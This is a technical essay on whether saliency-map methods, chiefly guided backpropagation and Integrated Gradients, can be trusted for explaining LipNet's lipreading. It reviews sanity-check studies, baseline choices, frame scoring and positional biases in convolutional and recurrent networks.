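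Deconvolution keeps the positive output weights too, but it also includes filters that don't match the patch, so in this simple network it produces noise. If a max-pooling layer is added, deconvolution also redraws the input, because pooling mostly selects active units, whose filters do match the patch.

This requires enough filters for the averages to settle, though fewer are needed when the filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of 1,000 random 3-by-3 colour filters would keep the error below 0.1, but in practice far fewer gave a recognisable picture. With 256 random 7-by-7 filters, the guided map showed the tabby cat in the input photo. A fully connected random network with 4,096 hidden units gave only noise.

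Training changes the guided map but doesn't remove the problem. The first layer of a trained network mostly detects edges, so patches without edges drop out of the map and a neat outline remains. Nie and colleagues mixed trained and random weights in VGG-16, a network for classifying photographs. With trained convolution layers, the guided map looked almost the same whether the dense layers above them had trained or random weights. They also altered a photo of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby. The plain gradient map changed a lot, but the guided map hardly changed.

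Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They analysed the $z^+$ rule, which some forms of a method called layer-wise relevance propagation use. It shares out the score of each unit among the units below in proportion to their positive contributions. Going down a layer then means multiplying by a matrix with no negative entries, and such multiplications make different signals more alike. For example, take

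$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and the signals $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which have nothing in common. One multiplication by $A$ turns them into $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, two into $(5,4)$ and $(4,5)$, and three into $(14,13)$ and $(13,14)$. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two signals point the same way, goes from 0 to 0.8, 0.976 and 0.997. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which sends every signal in the same direction. The layers near the output can then make the whole map brighter or dimmer, but they can't change what it shows.

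Their theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, because its weight matrices contain negative numbers and its discarding step is not a matrix multiplication. They tested this rule by sending pairs of random signals down from the final layers of VGG-16 and of ResNet-50, another photo classifier, and comparing what arrived near the input. With guided backpropagation, the cosine similarity rose to at least 0.99. So the proof explains a closely related method, and guided backpropagation behaves the same way, probably for the reason Nie and colleagues give.

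Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extended the geometric argument to several rules and to any random weights that point equally in all directions. In their experiments on VGG-16, the map moved closer to the input as they applied the modified rule to more layers, but a trained network's map resembled the input less than a random one's. In an image of a bird, the trained network's map lost the leaves and branches but kept the bird's edges. They read such maps more charitably, as showing which input information gets through the network rather than how much each pixel matters. This seems about right. A guided map does contain information about a trained network, but mostly about what the early filters respond to.

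### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. In their weight randomisation test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and recomputed the map of the same image after each step. They also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others trained. Their networks included Inception v3, a photo classifier that they randomised in 17 stages, and small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They compared the original and recomputed maps using rank correlation between pixel scores and measures of visual similarity.

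When the model's weights were randomized, plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps did not, even when every weight was random. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients were in between. Their signed scores stopped correlating with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the bird in the photo was still visible. Both methods multiply by the input, so its outline can survive even when the gradient is meaningless. Many saliency maps take absolute values, which hides the change in the signed scores.

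In the label randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels until it got more than 95% of the training examples right, which it could do only by memorising them. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Plain gradient maps again changed substantially. Guided maps changed visibly this time, but for a handwritten zero they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and someone looking only at the map could easily have accepted it.

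Plain gradients can also highlight edges regardless of what a model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues analyze a network with one random 3-by-3 filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. This pattern is the same throughout a flat region but changes at an edge, so the outline shows up in the map even though the network is untrained. An outline of the lips in a plain gradient map would therefore also be weak evidence that the model relies on them.

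### Objections to the tests

Adebayo and colleagues' result for guided backpropagation was partly wrong. Sixt and colleagues found a bug in the code that kept the guided maps identical when the early layers were randomized. With the bug fixed, the maps still did not depend on the later layers, so the criticism holds only for those layers. The corrected result also fits the finding of Nie and colleagues that a random first layer blurs the guided map. A partial replication, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), confirmed Adebayo and colleagues' other finding, that methods that leave the gradient unmodified do respond to random weights.

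Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. If the maps of a trained and a random network both highlight it, both may be correct, so their similarity is little evidence about the method. They built tasks in which a trained network should rely on a different part of the image than a random one. In one, the image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, they put two small photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from the same group of five classes. Guided backpropagation passed both tests, with maps that highlighted the relevant object and differed from those of random networks.

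This objection to the original test is fair, but it only partly defends guided backpropagation. In the paired photos, the baboon's group never determined the label, so training could have taught the convolution layers to ignore it. A guided map would reflect that even on Nie and colleagues' account. It is more doubtful whether the map can distinguish between outputs of the same trained network. When Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, the failing methods gave almost identical maps.

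Binder and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Zheng and colleagues, raise a third objection. Randomising a network from the top down tends to preserve the scale of its activations, so the units that were strongly active still dominate the map. A method could then fail the randomisation test and still do well on tests that cover up the pixels it scores highly. Zheng and colleagues doubt this explanation, because maps made from only the strongest 10% of active units and only the weakest 10% became indistinguishable in the higher layers. But the two kinds of test do conflict. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) compared methods on VGG-16 by altering pixels in order of their scores and measuring the effect on the prediction. Guided backpropagation scored 2.30, Integrated Gradients 1.85 and a random order 1.59, with higher being better. Zimmermann and Loho tuned the layer at which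 guided backpropagation stopped and did no comparable tuning for Integrated Gradients, but the result is still respectable. Zheng and colleagues' account would predict it, because pixels with high guided scores feed many active units, and removing them disrupts almost any prediction.

Researchers still use the weight randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier and reported that the maps changed a great deal. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey judge that plain gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and layer-wise relevance propagation pass, Grad-CAM partly passes, and deconvolution and guided backpropagation fail. However, Sixt and colleagues found that several common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation fail. Sarpong and Commey caution that each result applies to a particular implementation and dataset. None of these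 results comes from a lipreading network.

### What this means for LipNet's maps

Unlike a photo classifier, LipNet has two GRU layers between its convolution layers and its output. Assael and colleagues write that all of LipNet's layers use ReLUs, but their equations for the GRUs contain sigmoid and tanh functions. The guided rule changes gradients only at ReLUs, so negative signals pass through both GRU layers normally. The true gradient therefore reaches the top of the convolution layers. It has 1,728 numbers for each of the 75 time steps and depends on the target and on the moment in the clip. The guided rule starts to discard signals only after that point, at three successive ReLUs.

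Sixt and colleagues tested a comparable mixture on photographs, using the plain gradient in the dense layers at the top of VGG-16 and a modified rule in the convolution layers. When they randomised the network, the main change in the maps was that some regions became brighter and others dimmer, while the details within each region stayed the same.

If LipNet behaves the same way, the outlines of the lips within a frame are the most doubtful part of its maps, while the differences in brightness between frames may be partly reliable, because the GRUs help to set them. This is an inference from photo classifiers, and Sixt and colleagues say that working out how GRUs affect the problem would take further research. LipNet's first layer has only 32 filters, each spanning 225 numbers (three frames of 5 by 5 pixels in three colours), so it might redraw the input less faithfully than the networks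 that Nie and colleagues tested. But those filters also span time, so what they redraw could include movement, and then a frame in which the lips move quickly would be bright whatever the word. Assael and colleagues observed that the scores drop during the steady vowel of "please", which would also be expected if the map simply detected motion.

A fairly cheap experiment would settle much of this. Take a set of GRID clips and compute four versions of each map with the same target:

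| Weights | Backward rule | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| All trained | Guided | LipNet's original method |
| All trained | Plain gradient | Whether the ranking of frames depends on the rule |
| GRUs and final layer random | Guided | Whether the ranking depends on how the network turns mouth shapes into letters |
| All random | Guided | Whether the ranking depends on training at all |

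The alignment should come from the trained network in all four, because a random network would output different symbols and so change the target. The test should compare the ranking of the 75 frames rather than the saliency pattern within each frame. Yona and Greenfeld's objection applies fully to those patterns, since every crop contains one large, centred mouth. Even the frame rankings will probably agree somewhat between trained and random versions, because an untrained GRU also tends to respond most to the frames nearest the chosen step. Repeating the test with many clips and several sets of random weights would therefore help.

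If guided backpropagation ranked the frames the same way when the GRUs had random weights, its ranking would not be evidence about how LipNet recognises words. If the ranking changed, and the one from trained weights agreed with the plain gradient's, the claim about timing would at least not depend on the guided rule. Assael and colleagues report neither comparison. Until someone makes both, the plain gradient is the safer choice for LipNet because, although it is noisy, we know what quantity it measures.

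### Choosing a baseline clip

Integrated Gradients avoids the problems of the guided rule and handles saturation, but it needs a baseline that represents "no information", and it isn't obvious what that looks like for silent video. Sarpong and Commey describe an all-zero input as the default in many programs, and for photographs with ordinary pixel values this input is black. For LipNet, however, Assael and colleagues subtract each colour channel's training-set average and divide by its standard deviation, so zero is the average colour of a mouth crop, roughly a light brown. A black clip has values of about −6.3 for red, −4.6 for green and −3.6 for blue, far outside anything the network normally receives.

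Because the score of a pixel includes the factor $x_i-x'_i$, a pixel that matches the baseline always scores zero. Each baseline therefore has its own blind spot:

| Baseline | What scores zero automatically | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Black clip | Dark pixels | Ignores the dark gap of an open mouth |
| Clip of average colour | Skin close to the average colour | Blank frames contain no face |
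| One mouth frame repeated | Anything that looks the same in that frame | Ignores the mouth shape in the chosen frame |

The black clip is the worst of these baselines for lipreading. The opening between the lips is one of the best clues to a vowel, but Integrated Gradients would give it almost no credit because it is dark. With the average-colour clip, the dark opening, the teeth and the edges of the lips can all receive credit, so it is a reasonable default. However, the path from it to the real clip passes through faded faces unlike anything in the training data.

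A frozen mouth is the baseline that comes closest to testing which *movements* the network uses, because it keeps the speaker, the lighting and the position of the face, and removes only the change over time. Razlighi and colleagues used a comparison clip of this kind. With Integrated Gradients, the choice of frame matters. If the frozen frame shows closed lips, the closed lips of the "p" in "please" look much like the baseline and score close to zero, even if the network depends on them entirely. Repeating the calculation with an open-mouthed frame would reveal that dependence. The inputs between the baseline and the real clip are also a little odd, because halfway along the path every frame blends two images of the mouth.

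Sarpong and Commey also describe an expected baseline, which averages the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data. For LipNet, these could be other clips of the same speaker. No single mouth shape would then be invisible, but the map would show why the output differs from the network's output for this speaker's typical sentence, which is a vaguer comparison.

A result from Kindermans and colleagues shows how easily a baseline can change without anyone noticing. As *Saliency Maps* recounts it, they added the same constant to every input and adjusted the biases in the network's first layer to compensate. The original network $f_1$ and the shifted one $f_2$ then satisfy

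$$f_2(x+m)=f_1(x),$$

where $m$ is the constant shift. The two networks make the same predictions and have the same gradients, yet some of the explanations changed. One can see why from the formulas. Gradient times input becomes $(x_i+m_i)\,\partial S/\partial x_i$, which contains an extra term that has nothing to do with the video. Integrated Gradients from zero in the shifted network gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients from $-m$ in the original. If one shifts the baseline along with the data, the scores don't change at all, and the plain gradient never changes.

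Two people using LipNet could choose different baselines by accident. One might feed it standardised colours, as Assael and colleagues did, while the other builds the standardisation into the first layer and feeds it raw pixels. Their networks would give identical transcripts, but a zero input would be average colour in the first and black in the second. Their Integrated Gradients maps would therefore differ, most of all in the dark opening of the mouth. Reports need to describe what the baseline clip looks like, because "zero baseline" is ambiguous.

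## Turning pixel scores into frame scores, and how the network's structure shifts them in time

The saliency map of a LipNet clip has 375,000 pixel scores, whatever the target and backward rule. A claim about timing, such as that the network depends most on the frames where the lips close, needs only 75 scores, one per frame. There are several ways to combine pixel scores into frame scores, and they can rank the frames differently. Even with a sensible frame score, some frames will probably score higher just because of how the network connects its inputs to its outputs.

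### Combining 5,000 pixels into one number

Suppose that in frame A all 5,000 pixels of the mouth crop have a gradient of size 0.01, half of them positive and half negative. In frame B, 50 pixels have a gradient of 0.5 and the rest have none. Counting one number per pixel, the usual frame scores are:

| Frame score | Frame A | Frame B | What it measures, for a plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 50 | 25 | Largest effect if every pixel can change by a small fixed amount |
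| Maximum absolute value | 0.01 | 0.5 | Largest effect if only one pixel can change by that amount |
| Square root of summed squares | 0.71 | 3.5 | Largest effect for a fixed total of squared changes |
| Signed sum | 0 | 25 | Effect of brightening the whole frame evenly |

The sum of absolute values ranks frame A first, and the maximum ranks frame B first. Both rankings are valid because the sum measures saliency across the whole frame, while the maximum measures only its most salient pixel. If a paper reports only "the most salient frame", readers can't tell which measure it used.

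Plain gradients are noisy, and the noise can't cancel when their absolute values are summed, so frame A might contain nothing but noise. The maximum depends on a single pixel, and LipNet's pooling layers make this worse by sending each gradient back to only one cell in every block of four. The square root of summed squares is a reasonable compromise because it favours concentrated evidence, such as a narrow gap between the lips, without depending on one pixel. If the ranking of the frames changes a lot between these scores, any claim about the top frame is weak.

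The signed sum is a poor choice for plain gradients, because it measures how the output would change if the whole frame got slightly brighter, which few people want to know. It is the natural choice for Integrated Gradients because, by completeness, a frame's signed sum is its share of the difference in output between the real clip and the baseline. Taking absolute values before summing would destroy this property. A signed sum near zero is still ambiguous, since the frame may contain no evidence or strong evidence in both directions. In *READ*, a method for explaining video classifiers, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) deal with the same ambiguity by dividing the absolute value of the signed sum by the sum of the absolute values. This ratio is 1 when all contributions agree and 0 when they cancel completely, and it could also be reported for each frame of a lipreading clip.

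### Keeping the frames on one scale

Programs often stretch an image's values to fill the range from black to white before displaying it. If a program scales each frame separately, the largest gradient in every frame appears white, whether it is 0.5 or 0.005. Separate scaling still shows *where* in a frame the gradients are large, but readers can't use brightness to compare frames.

Assael and colleagues don't give a rule for scaling their pictures or for scoring frames. They judge the attention level by eye, and say it drops during the vowel of "please" and resumes at the "z". This suggests they used one scale for the whole word, but doesn't prove it, because a separately scaled frame can also look dim if one pixel is much brighter than the rest.

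Using one scale for the whole clip and printing the 75 frame scores as a graph under the pictures fixes this problem. To compare clips, each frame's score can be divided by the clip's total to give its share. The raw totals for "please" and "lay" aren't comparable because they depend on how confident the network was.

### Seven frames behind every mouth feature

Each of LipNet's three convolution layers combines three neighbouring frames, so a feature in the first layer depends on three frames, one in the second on five, and one in the third on seven. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) gives the same arithmetic for photographs, where three layers of 3-by-3 filters cover an area of 7 by 7 pixels. At 25 frames a second, seven frames last 280 milliseconds. The word "please" takes up about ten frames in LipNet's figure, or 400 milliseconds, so a single feature can draw on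 most of the word before the recurrent layers process it.

The seven frames don't count equally. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed that the gradient of one output unit tends to form a bell shape, because central pixels reach that unit by more paths than pixels at the edge. With three layers one can count the paths. From the earliest frame to the latest there are

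$$1,\;3,\;6,\;7,\;6,\;3,\;1,$$

which makes 27 in total. If all the weights were equal, the middle three frames would have 70% of the gradient. With random weights, the *variance* of the gradient follows these numbers, so its typical size follows their square roots and the curve is flatter. The outermost frames then have gradients about 38% as large as the middle one. Training can change the shape, since nothing stops a network from learning to put most of its weight on an outer frame.

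Maps that go all the way back to the pixels keep their frame-by-frame resolution, so if a pixel in frame 4 has a large gradient, the output is sensitive to frame 4. But because the network convolves over time, the frames with high scores may not be the ones where an event happens. Take a detector with weights −1, 0 and 1 on three successive frames, which responds to change. If the lips part in frame 2, the detector fires there, but its gradient falls on frames 1 and 3 and is zero on frame 2. Someone comparing the map with the video would conclude that the network ignored the parting of the lips. Grad-CAM does lose resolution in time, because it stops at the third layer, where each time step stands for up to seven frames.

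Frames at the ends of a clip also have fewer paths through the three layers. A frame in the middle has 27, while the first frame has only 13 because there are no positions before it. This would matter if Assael and colleagues made their map from a clip cut to the single word, with the closed lips of the "p" in its first frame. High scores at the start of "please" would then be more impressive, because the first frame is at a disadvantage.

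### How gradients fade in recurrent layers

After the convolutions, the signal passes through two bidirectional GRU layers. At each step, a GRU mixes its old memory $h_{t-1}$ with a new candidate $\tilde h_t$:

$$h_t=(1-\lambda_t)\,h_{t-1}+\lambda_t\,\tilde h_t,$$

where $\lambda_t$, the update gate, is a number between 0 and 1 for each memory cell. The most direct route for a gradient going back $k$ steps multiplies it by $1-\lambda$ at every step. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, about 35% survives ten steps and 7% survives 25, which is one second of video. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, only 0.1% survives ten steps.

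The gradient also flows through the candidate and the gates, because both depend on the old memory. These routes can slow the decline or reverse it. If all the routes together multiply the gradient by 1.1 per step, it grows elevenfold in a second, and distant frames look more important than near ones. Gates are meant to let a network keep information for longer, but its gradients can still fade even when it keeps enough to be accurate.

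Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this on data where they knew which inputs mattered. Their networks were mostly LSTMs, an older relative of the GRU whose forget gate does a similar job to $1-\lambda$. Each example was random noise, with 100 features over 100 time steps. Within one box of cells, they added 1 for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so the box was the only evidence about the class. They put the box early (steps 0 to 30), in the middle (30 to 70) or late (70 to 100), and the network gave its answer after the last step.

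| Network | Early box: accuracy, overlap | Middle box: accuracy, overlap | Late box: accuracy, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.019 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 50.7%, 0.000 | 53.2%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.013 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%, 0.103 | 100%, 0.124 | 100%, 0.110 |

Overlap here is the similarity between the saliency map and the absolute values of the input. Those values include the noise, so even a perfect map of the box would score well below 1.

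Much of this table is weaker evidence than it looks. With the early box, the ordinary LSTM was close to guessing, so a map that assigned the box no importance was correct. The middle box is more informative, because the LSTM classified 98.6% of the examples correctly, which it could do only by using the box, yet its map had no measurable overlap with it. The network relied on those steps even though small changes in them barely affected its output.

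The same thing happened with real data. Ismail and colleagues trained networks to identify which of two tasks a person was doing from brain scans. Each recording had 38 steps of the task followed by 10 steps of rest. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance. But more than 70% of the LSTM's top-scoring features came from the rest period, and removing the top-scoring tenth of its features lowered accuracy by only 2 points.

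Their remedy, input-cell attention, feeds each step a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far, which gives the gradient a short route back to every step. It worked well, but it changes the network, so applying it to LipNet would show what the modified model relies on rather than LipNet itself.

I expect the problem to take another form in LipNet, which outputs a symbol at every step instead of one answer at the end.

 

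Fading gradients would then bias the scores toward the frames around each letter's output step rather than toward the end of the clip. In a map for "please", a dark frame from the earlier word "four" would be poor evidence that the network doesn't use that word.

Trained speech networks respond to neighbouring sounds. In *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves, Mohamed and Hinton (2013) plotted the input gradients of two individual outputs, "ah" and "p", for an audio network with bidirectional LSTMs and CTC. The sensitivity extended into the surrounding sounds. They suggest that because a CTC network has no separate language model, it may learn from the audio which sounds go together. The plot shows only one utterance, but the network's design is close to LipNet's.

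### Right moment, wrong features

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) followed this up with 70 synthetic datasets, most with 50 features over 50 time steps. They varied the position, size and shape of the informative region and the kind of noise around it. They trained LSTMs, LSTMs with input-cell attention, temporal convolutional networks and transformers, and kept the models with more than 95% accuracy. They then applied ten saliency methods to these models, including plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

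The methods were generally better at finding the informative time steps than at finding the informative features within them. When a step mattered, nearly every feature in it got a high score. This weakness matters less for lipreading, where the claim is about which frames the model relies on, not which pixels. However, the type of network affected the results more than the saliency method did, and LSTMs did worst. Masking the features that a map ranked highest did not clearly hurt an LSTM's accuracy more than masking features at random. LipNet has convolutions followed by GRU layers, so these results don't settle how well saliency maps would work on it.

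Their remedy for existing networks is temporal saliency rescaling, which has two steps:

1. Mask one time step, recompute the whole map, and add up the absolute changes in all its scores. Repeat for every time step.
2. In the time steps where this total is above a threshold, do the same for each feature. The final score of a feature at a given time is the product of the two totals.

With plain gradients on a convolutional network, rescaling modestly raised a combined measure of precision and recall, from 0.331 to 0.399 when the informative box was always in the middle and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. The full procedure would take a great deal of computation for LipNet, which has 15,000 input numbers per frame, but frame scores need only the first step, which adds 75 saliency maps.

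Still, this method scores a frame indirectly. The total measures how much masking the frame changes the *explanation*, but most people want to know how much it changes the *output*. Anyone who has made the 75 masked clips can measure that directly by running them through the network, a simple frame-removal test that needs no backward passes.

### Video classifiers that favour the first frame

The clearest recent evidence of a structural bias in video comes from Trędowicz and colleagues, who worked with VideoMamba, a state-space model. Like a recurrent network, it reads a sequence piece by piece and keeps a memory of fixed size. It reads the video in both directions, and in the backward pass it reaches the position from which it takes its answer right after the video's first frame. That frame has therefore had the least time to fade from memory.

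They computed frame scores for 300 clips from Kinetics, a collection of videos of human actions, with 16 frames per clip. If the top score fell on a random frame, it would be the first one in 6.2% of clips. For the middle-sized of three models, the results were:

| Method | Clips in which the first frame scored highest |
|---|---|
| Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM | 86.7% |
| MambaLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation | 67.0% |
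| READ, their own method | 28.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.7% |

The decisive moment of an action is unlikely to come in the first frame of 87% of videos. But a first frame can be informative, for instance by showing a tennis court, so the methods were also run on 40 clips of pure noise. On models trained on Kinetics, the scores of Layer-CAM and MambaLRP still declined from the first frame to the last, which nothing in the noise could explain. Their correlations between score and frame number were about −0.5. READ's was −0.29, a milder form of the same bias.

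Integrated Gradients did best on the first-frame count, but its timing was no better than chance on COIN, a collection of instructional videos with the start and end of each step marked. Its highest-scoring frame fell inside the marked step in 46% to 49% of clips, depending on the model, compared with 44% to 52% for random scores and 53% to 59% for READ. A peak outside the step isn't always a mistake, since a model may recognise a task from what comes before or after. Trędowicz and colleagues were also comparing their own method with its rivals. Still, the result is a good reason to check frame scores from Integrated Gradients before relying on them.

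These models recognise actions rather than speech and give one output per clip, so the figures don't apply to LipNet, though the mechanism might. Layer-CAM's maps also changed almost completely when the researchers randomised the weights, so a method can pass a weight randomisation test and still score one frame higher because of its position.

### Comparing with an untrained copy

A correct gradient can still have this kind of position bias, because it will be larger near the output step if the network is more sensitive to frames there. The larger gradient doesn't by itself show that the network has learned something about those frames. To judge that, we need to know what the frame scores would look like without any learning.

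In an untrained LipNet, the frame scores would probably form a hump around the output step. An untrained GRU typically has update gates near 0.5, so the gradient along the direct route halves at every step, and in a bidirectional layer this happens on both sides. The convolutions add their own bell shape. This is inferred from the equations, and nobody seems to have measured it in a lipreading network, but research on audio supports it. Keshishian, Norman-Haignere and Mesgarani (2021), in *Understanding Adaptive, Multiscale Temporal Integration In Deep Speech Recognition Systems*, studied DeepSpeech2, which has two convolution layers, five bidirectional LSTM layers and a CTC output. They played the same piece of speech in two different contexts and found how long it had to be before a unit responded to it in nearly the same way both times. In an untrained copy, the typical length was already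 short, at 167 to 204 milliseconds across the LSTM layers. After training, it ranged from 58 milliseconds in the first convolution layer to 592 in the last LSTM layer.

Which positions get larger gradients depends on the network's design. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, measured gradients in text transformers with random weights and found a U shape, with much larger gradients for the first and last tokens than for those in the middle. A trained copy kept the U shape but also had sharp spikes where one document ended and another began. Since the U shape was present without training, only the spikes reflected learning. The language model in Llama-AVSR is of this general type, so its frame scores may have a similar positional bias unrelated to the speaker's mouth.

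For LipNet, one could make this comparison at a single output step, such as the one where the trained network outputs the "p" of "please", by differentiating the margin between "p" and a rival letter. One could then compute the 75 frame scores, convert them to shares of the total, and repeat the process with about twenty untrained copies, using the same clip, step and letters. A margin works better here than a probability because an untrained network gives every symbol a probability of about 1/28 at every step, while a trained network's probabilities are concentrated on one symbol at some steps and more spread out at others. With LipNet's summed target, this difference alone would change the curve.

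An untrained copy is an imperfect control because training also changes how much past input the network uses. Training roughly tripled the amount of speech that DeepSpeech2's last LSTM layer covered. A wider hump after training would show that the network had learned to use more context, but not that it had learned to rely on closed lips. Averaging the trained network's own curves over many letters and clips, lined up by output step, would provide a second control. If the closed-lip frames of "please" score well above both the untrained curve and this average, their position can't explain the high scores. If all three curves have the same shape, the bright frames mostly reflect when the network output the letter.

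## Reading the frame scores against the sounds of the word

Frame scores show which video frames the network's output was sensitive to. We can say those frames matter phonetically only if we also know what the speaker's mouth was doing in each one. Assael and colleagues worked this out by eye for "please" and "lay", using a phonetics textbook.

### "Please" and "lay"

Their reading of "please" covers ten frames:

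| Frames | What the mouth does | Saliency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lips press together for /p/, and the tongue touches the ridge behind the upper teeth, ready for /l/ | High |
| 2 | The lips part and let the air out | High |
| 3–4 | The jaw and lips open further, and the lips spread for the vowel | High, then falling |
| 4–8 | The lips hold the vowel | Low |
| 9–10 | The jaw and lips close slightly as the tongue rises for /z/ | High again |

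The paper states only that saliency drops considerably during the held vowel and resumes at the /z/. The drop implies that saliency was high at the start.

The lips hardly move in "lay". Most of the movement visible from the front is in the tongue, which rises to the ridge behind the upper teeth for /l/ in frames 2 to 6 and comes down for the vowel in frames 7 to 9. Assael and colleagues report that most of the saliency falls in these frames.

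The evidence consists of two words from one speaker, number 25 in GRID. Under either of the two data splits, the network had trained on other clips of this speaker. The paper gives no number for how well the saliency matches the sounds, and no second map for comparison, such as one from an untrained network. "Lay" is also a poor test because it has only two sounds, /l/ and a vowel, and the frames of both are counted as important, so the saliency could hardly have fallen anywhere else in the word.

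### An account that fits either result

The lips are nearly still both in frames 4 to 8 of "please", where saliency is low, and throughout "lay", where it is high. Assael and colleagues explain the difference in terms of the tongue, which is sensible phonetics, but they did so after seeing the maps. High saliency in the vowel of "please" would also have had a good explanation, since spread lips distinguish that vowel from the rounded one in "soon".

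In *Echoes of Phonetics*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) masked parts of the audio to find out which ones a speech recogniser needed for each word. Vowels came out as important for nearly their whole length, which they called consistent with phonetic knowledge because a vowel's steady portion is often enough to identify it. Phonetics is therefore used to explain why the steady portion is bright in this study and why it is dim in the video study. Both explanations could be right, since sound and video carry different information. But if phonetics can explain either result, finding a phonetic explanation is weak evidence that the map is correct.

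For both words, saliency is high when any visible part of the mouth is moving. But a map could show this pattern even if the network had learned nothing about speech.

### Motion, edges and network structure

Image motion is probably the strongest rival explanation, since guided backpropagation may simply reproduce the movement that LipNet's early filters detect. Movement is also useful for lipreading. When Assael and colleagues replaced the spatiotemporal convolutions with ones that process one frame at a time, the word error rate for unseen speakers rose from 11.4% to 26.7%. A map that follows motion is not necessarily wrong, but it can't show whether the network relies on the particular movements that distinguish words or reacts to movement in general.

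Lip edges are a weaker explanation for the timing of the saliency. They could explain why saliency is high along the outline of the mouth within a frame, but the edges of the spread lips stay visible throughout the vowel of "please", so a map that showed only edges shouldn't fade there.

The network's structure could produce the same pattern in a third way, because confident blanks add almost nothing to the gradient. If the network output the first letters of "please" early in the word and the last letters late, with confident blanks in between, the map could have two peaks with a dip in the middle, whatever the mouth was doing. The published figure shows the symbols but not their probabilities, so readers can't check this explanation.

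Some moments in a clip would separate these explanations. After the last word, the mouth closes and returns to rest, which is a large movement that identifies no word. If the map is bright there, motion is the better explanation. When a speaker holds the lips shut for several frames in the /b/ of "by", there is little motion but a lot of information, and the phonetic account predicts high saliency. (GRID's small vocabulary offers yet another explanation for some bright frames.)

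### What later researchers compared

Researchers have since made saliency maps for several related systems, and most of them compared something other than frames and sounds.

The most careful comparison is in Wand, Vu and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Investigations on End-to-End Audiovisual Fusion*. They trained networks to recognise single GRID words from sound and video together, and added recorded babble to the sound. They then summed the absolute gradients over each input and averaged them over frames and clips, so that each network had one number for its audio and one for its video. They expected video saliency to rise with the noise. After seeing this in 20 speakers, they tested it on 13 others:

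| Sound | Trained at this noise level: audio, video | Video's share | Trained at all noise levels: audio, video | Video's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.82, 3.92 | 68% | 1.87, 5.37 | 74% |
| Speech 5 dB louder than babble | 1.60, 4.66 | 74% | 1.89, 5.54 | 75% |
| Equally loud | 1.46, 5.13 | 78% | 1.88, 5.65 | 75% |
| Babble 5 dB louder than speech | 1.42, 5.93 | 81% | 2.05, 6.27 | 75% |

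Video saliency rose at every step, and all the differences were statistically significant. Unlike the readings of "please" and "lay", this result tested a prediction that could have failed. But the shares calculated from the averages in the table complicate the conclusion that the network adapts to the noise. Video's share rises clearly when a separate network is trained for each noise level. When a single network is given different amounts of noise, audio saliency rises too, and video's share goes up by only about one percentage point. Noise may simply have made such networks more sensitive to both audio and video. The absolute size of the shares means little, because each video frame contributes 3,200 numbers to the sum and each slice of audio only 27.

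In *Hearing Lips*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a lipreading network to imitate the internal features of a speech recogniser, which lowered the character error rate from 38.9% to 31.3% on Mandarin news clips. They compared SmoothGrad maps from the networks with and without this training by eye. Both networks highlighted the area around the mouth, but the ordinary network's bright regions were "more scattered". Less scatter may well go with better lipreading, but it describes where saliency falls within a frame, not which frames are most salient.

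Zhang and colleagues made their guided maps for the words "bin blue" from whole faces. They compared a normal network with one trained on faces with a random patch blanked out, and saw stronger saliency in the cheeks and eyebrows of the second. They also masked parts of the face to measure their effect on accuracy. They didn't use the phrase to test timing, though it would have suited such a test because both words begin with /b/, and one could check whether saliency peaks at both lip closures.

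MRI scans taken during speech show the inside of the mouth, so they are better suited to checking claims about the tongue. Pandey and Arif (2021), in *Silent Speech and Emotion Recognition from Vocal Tract Shape Dynamics*, trained a network based on LipNet on such scans. They published maps of one woman and one man saying "pleasure" and concluded that the network focused on the tongue and lip positions that distinguish the sounds. They attributed the differences between the two maps to anatomy. In the woman's clip, the network output "d" instead of "u", which they attributed to saliency in places that shouldn't matter.

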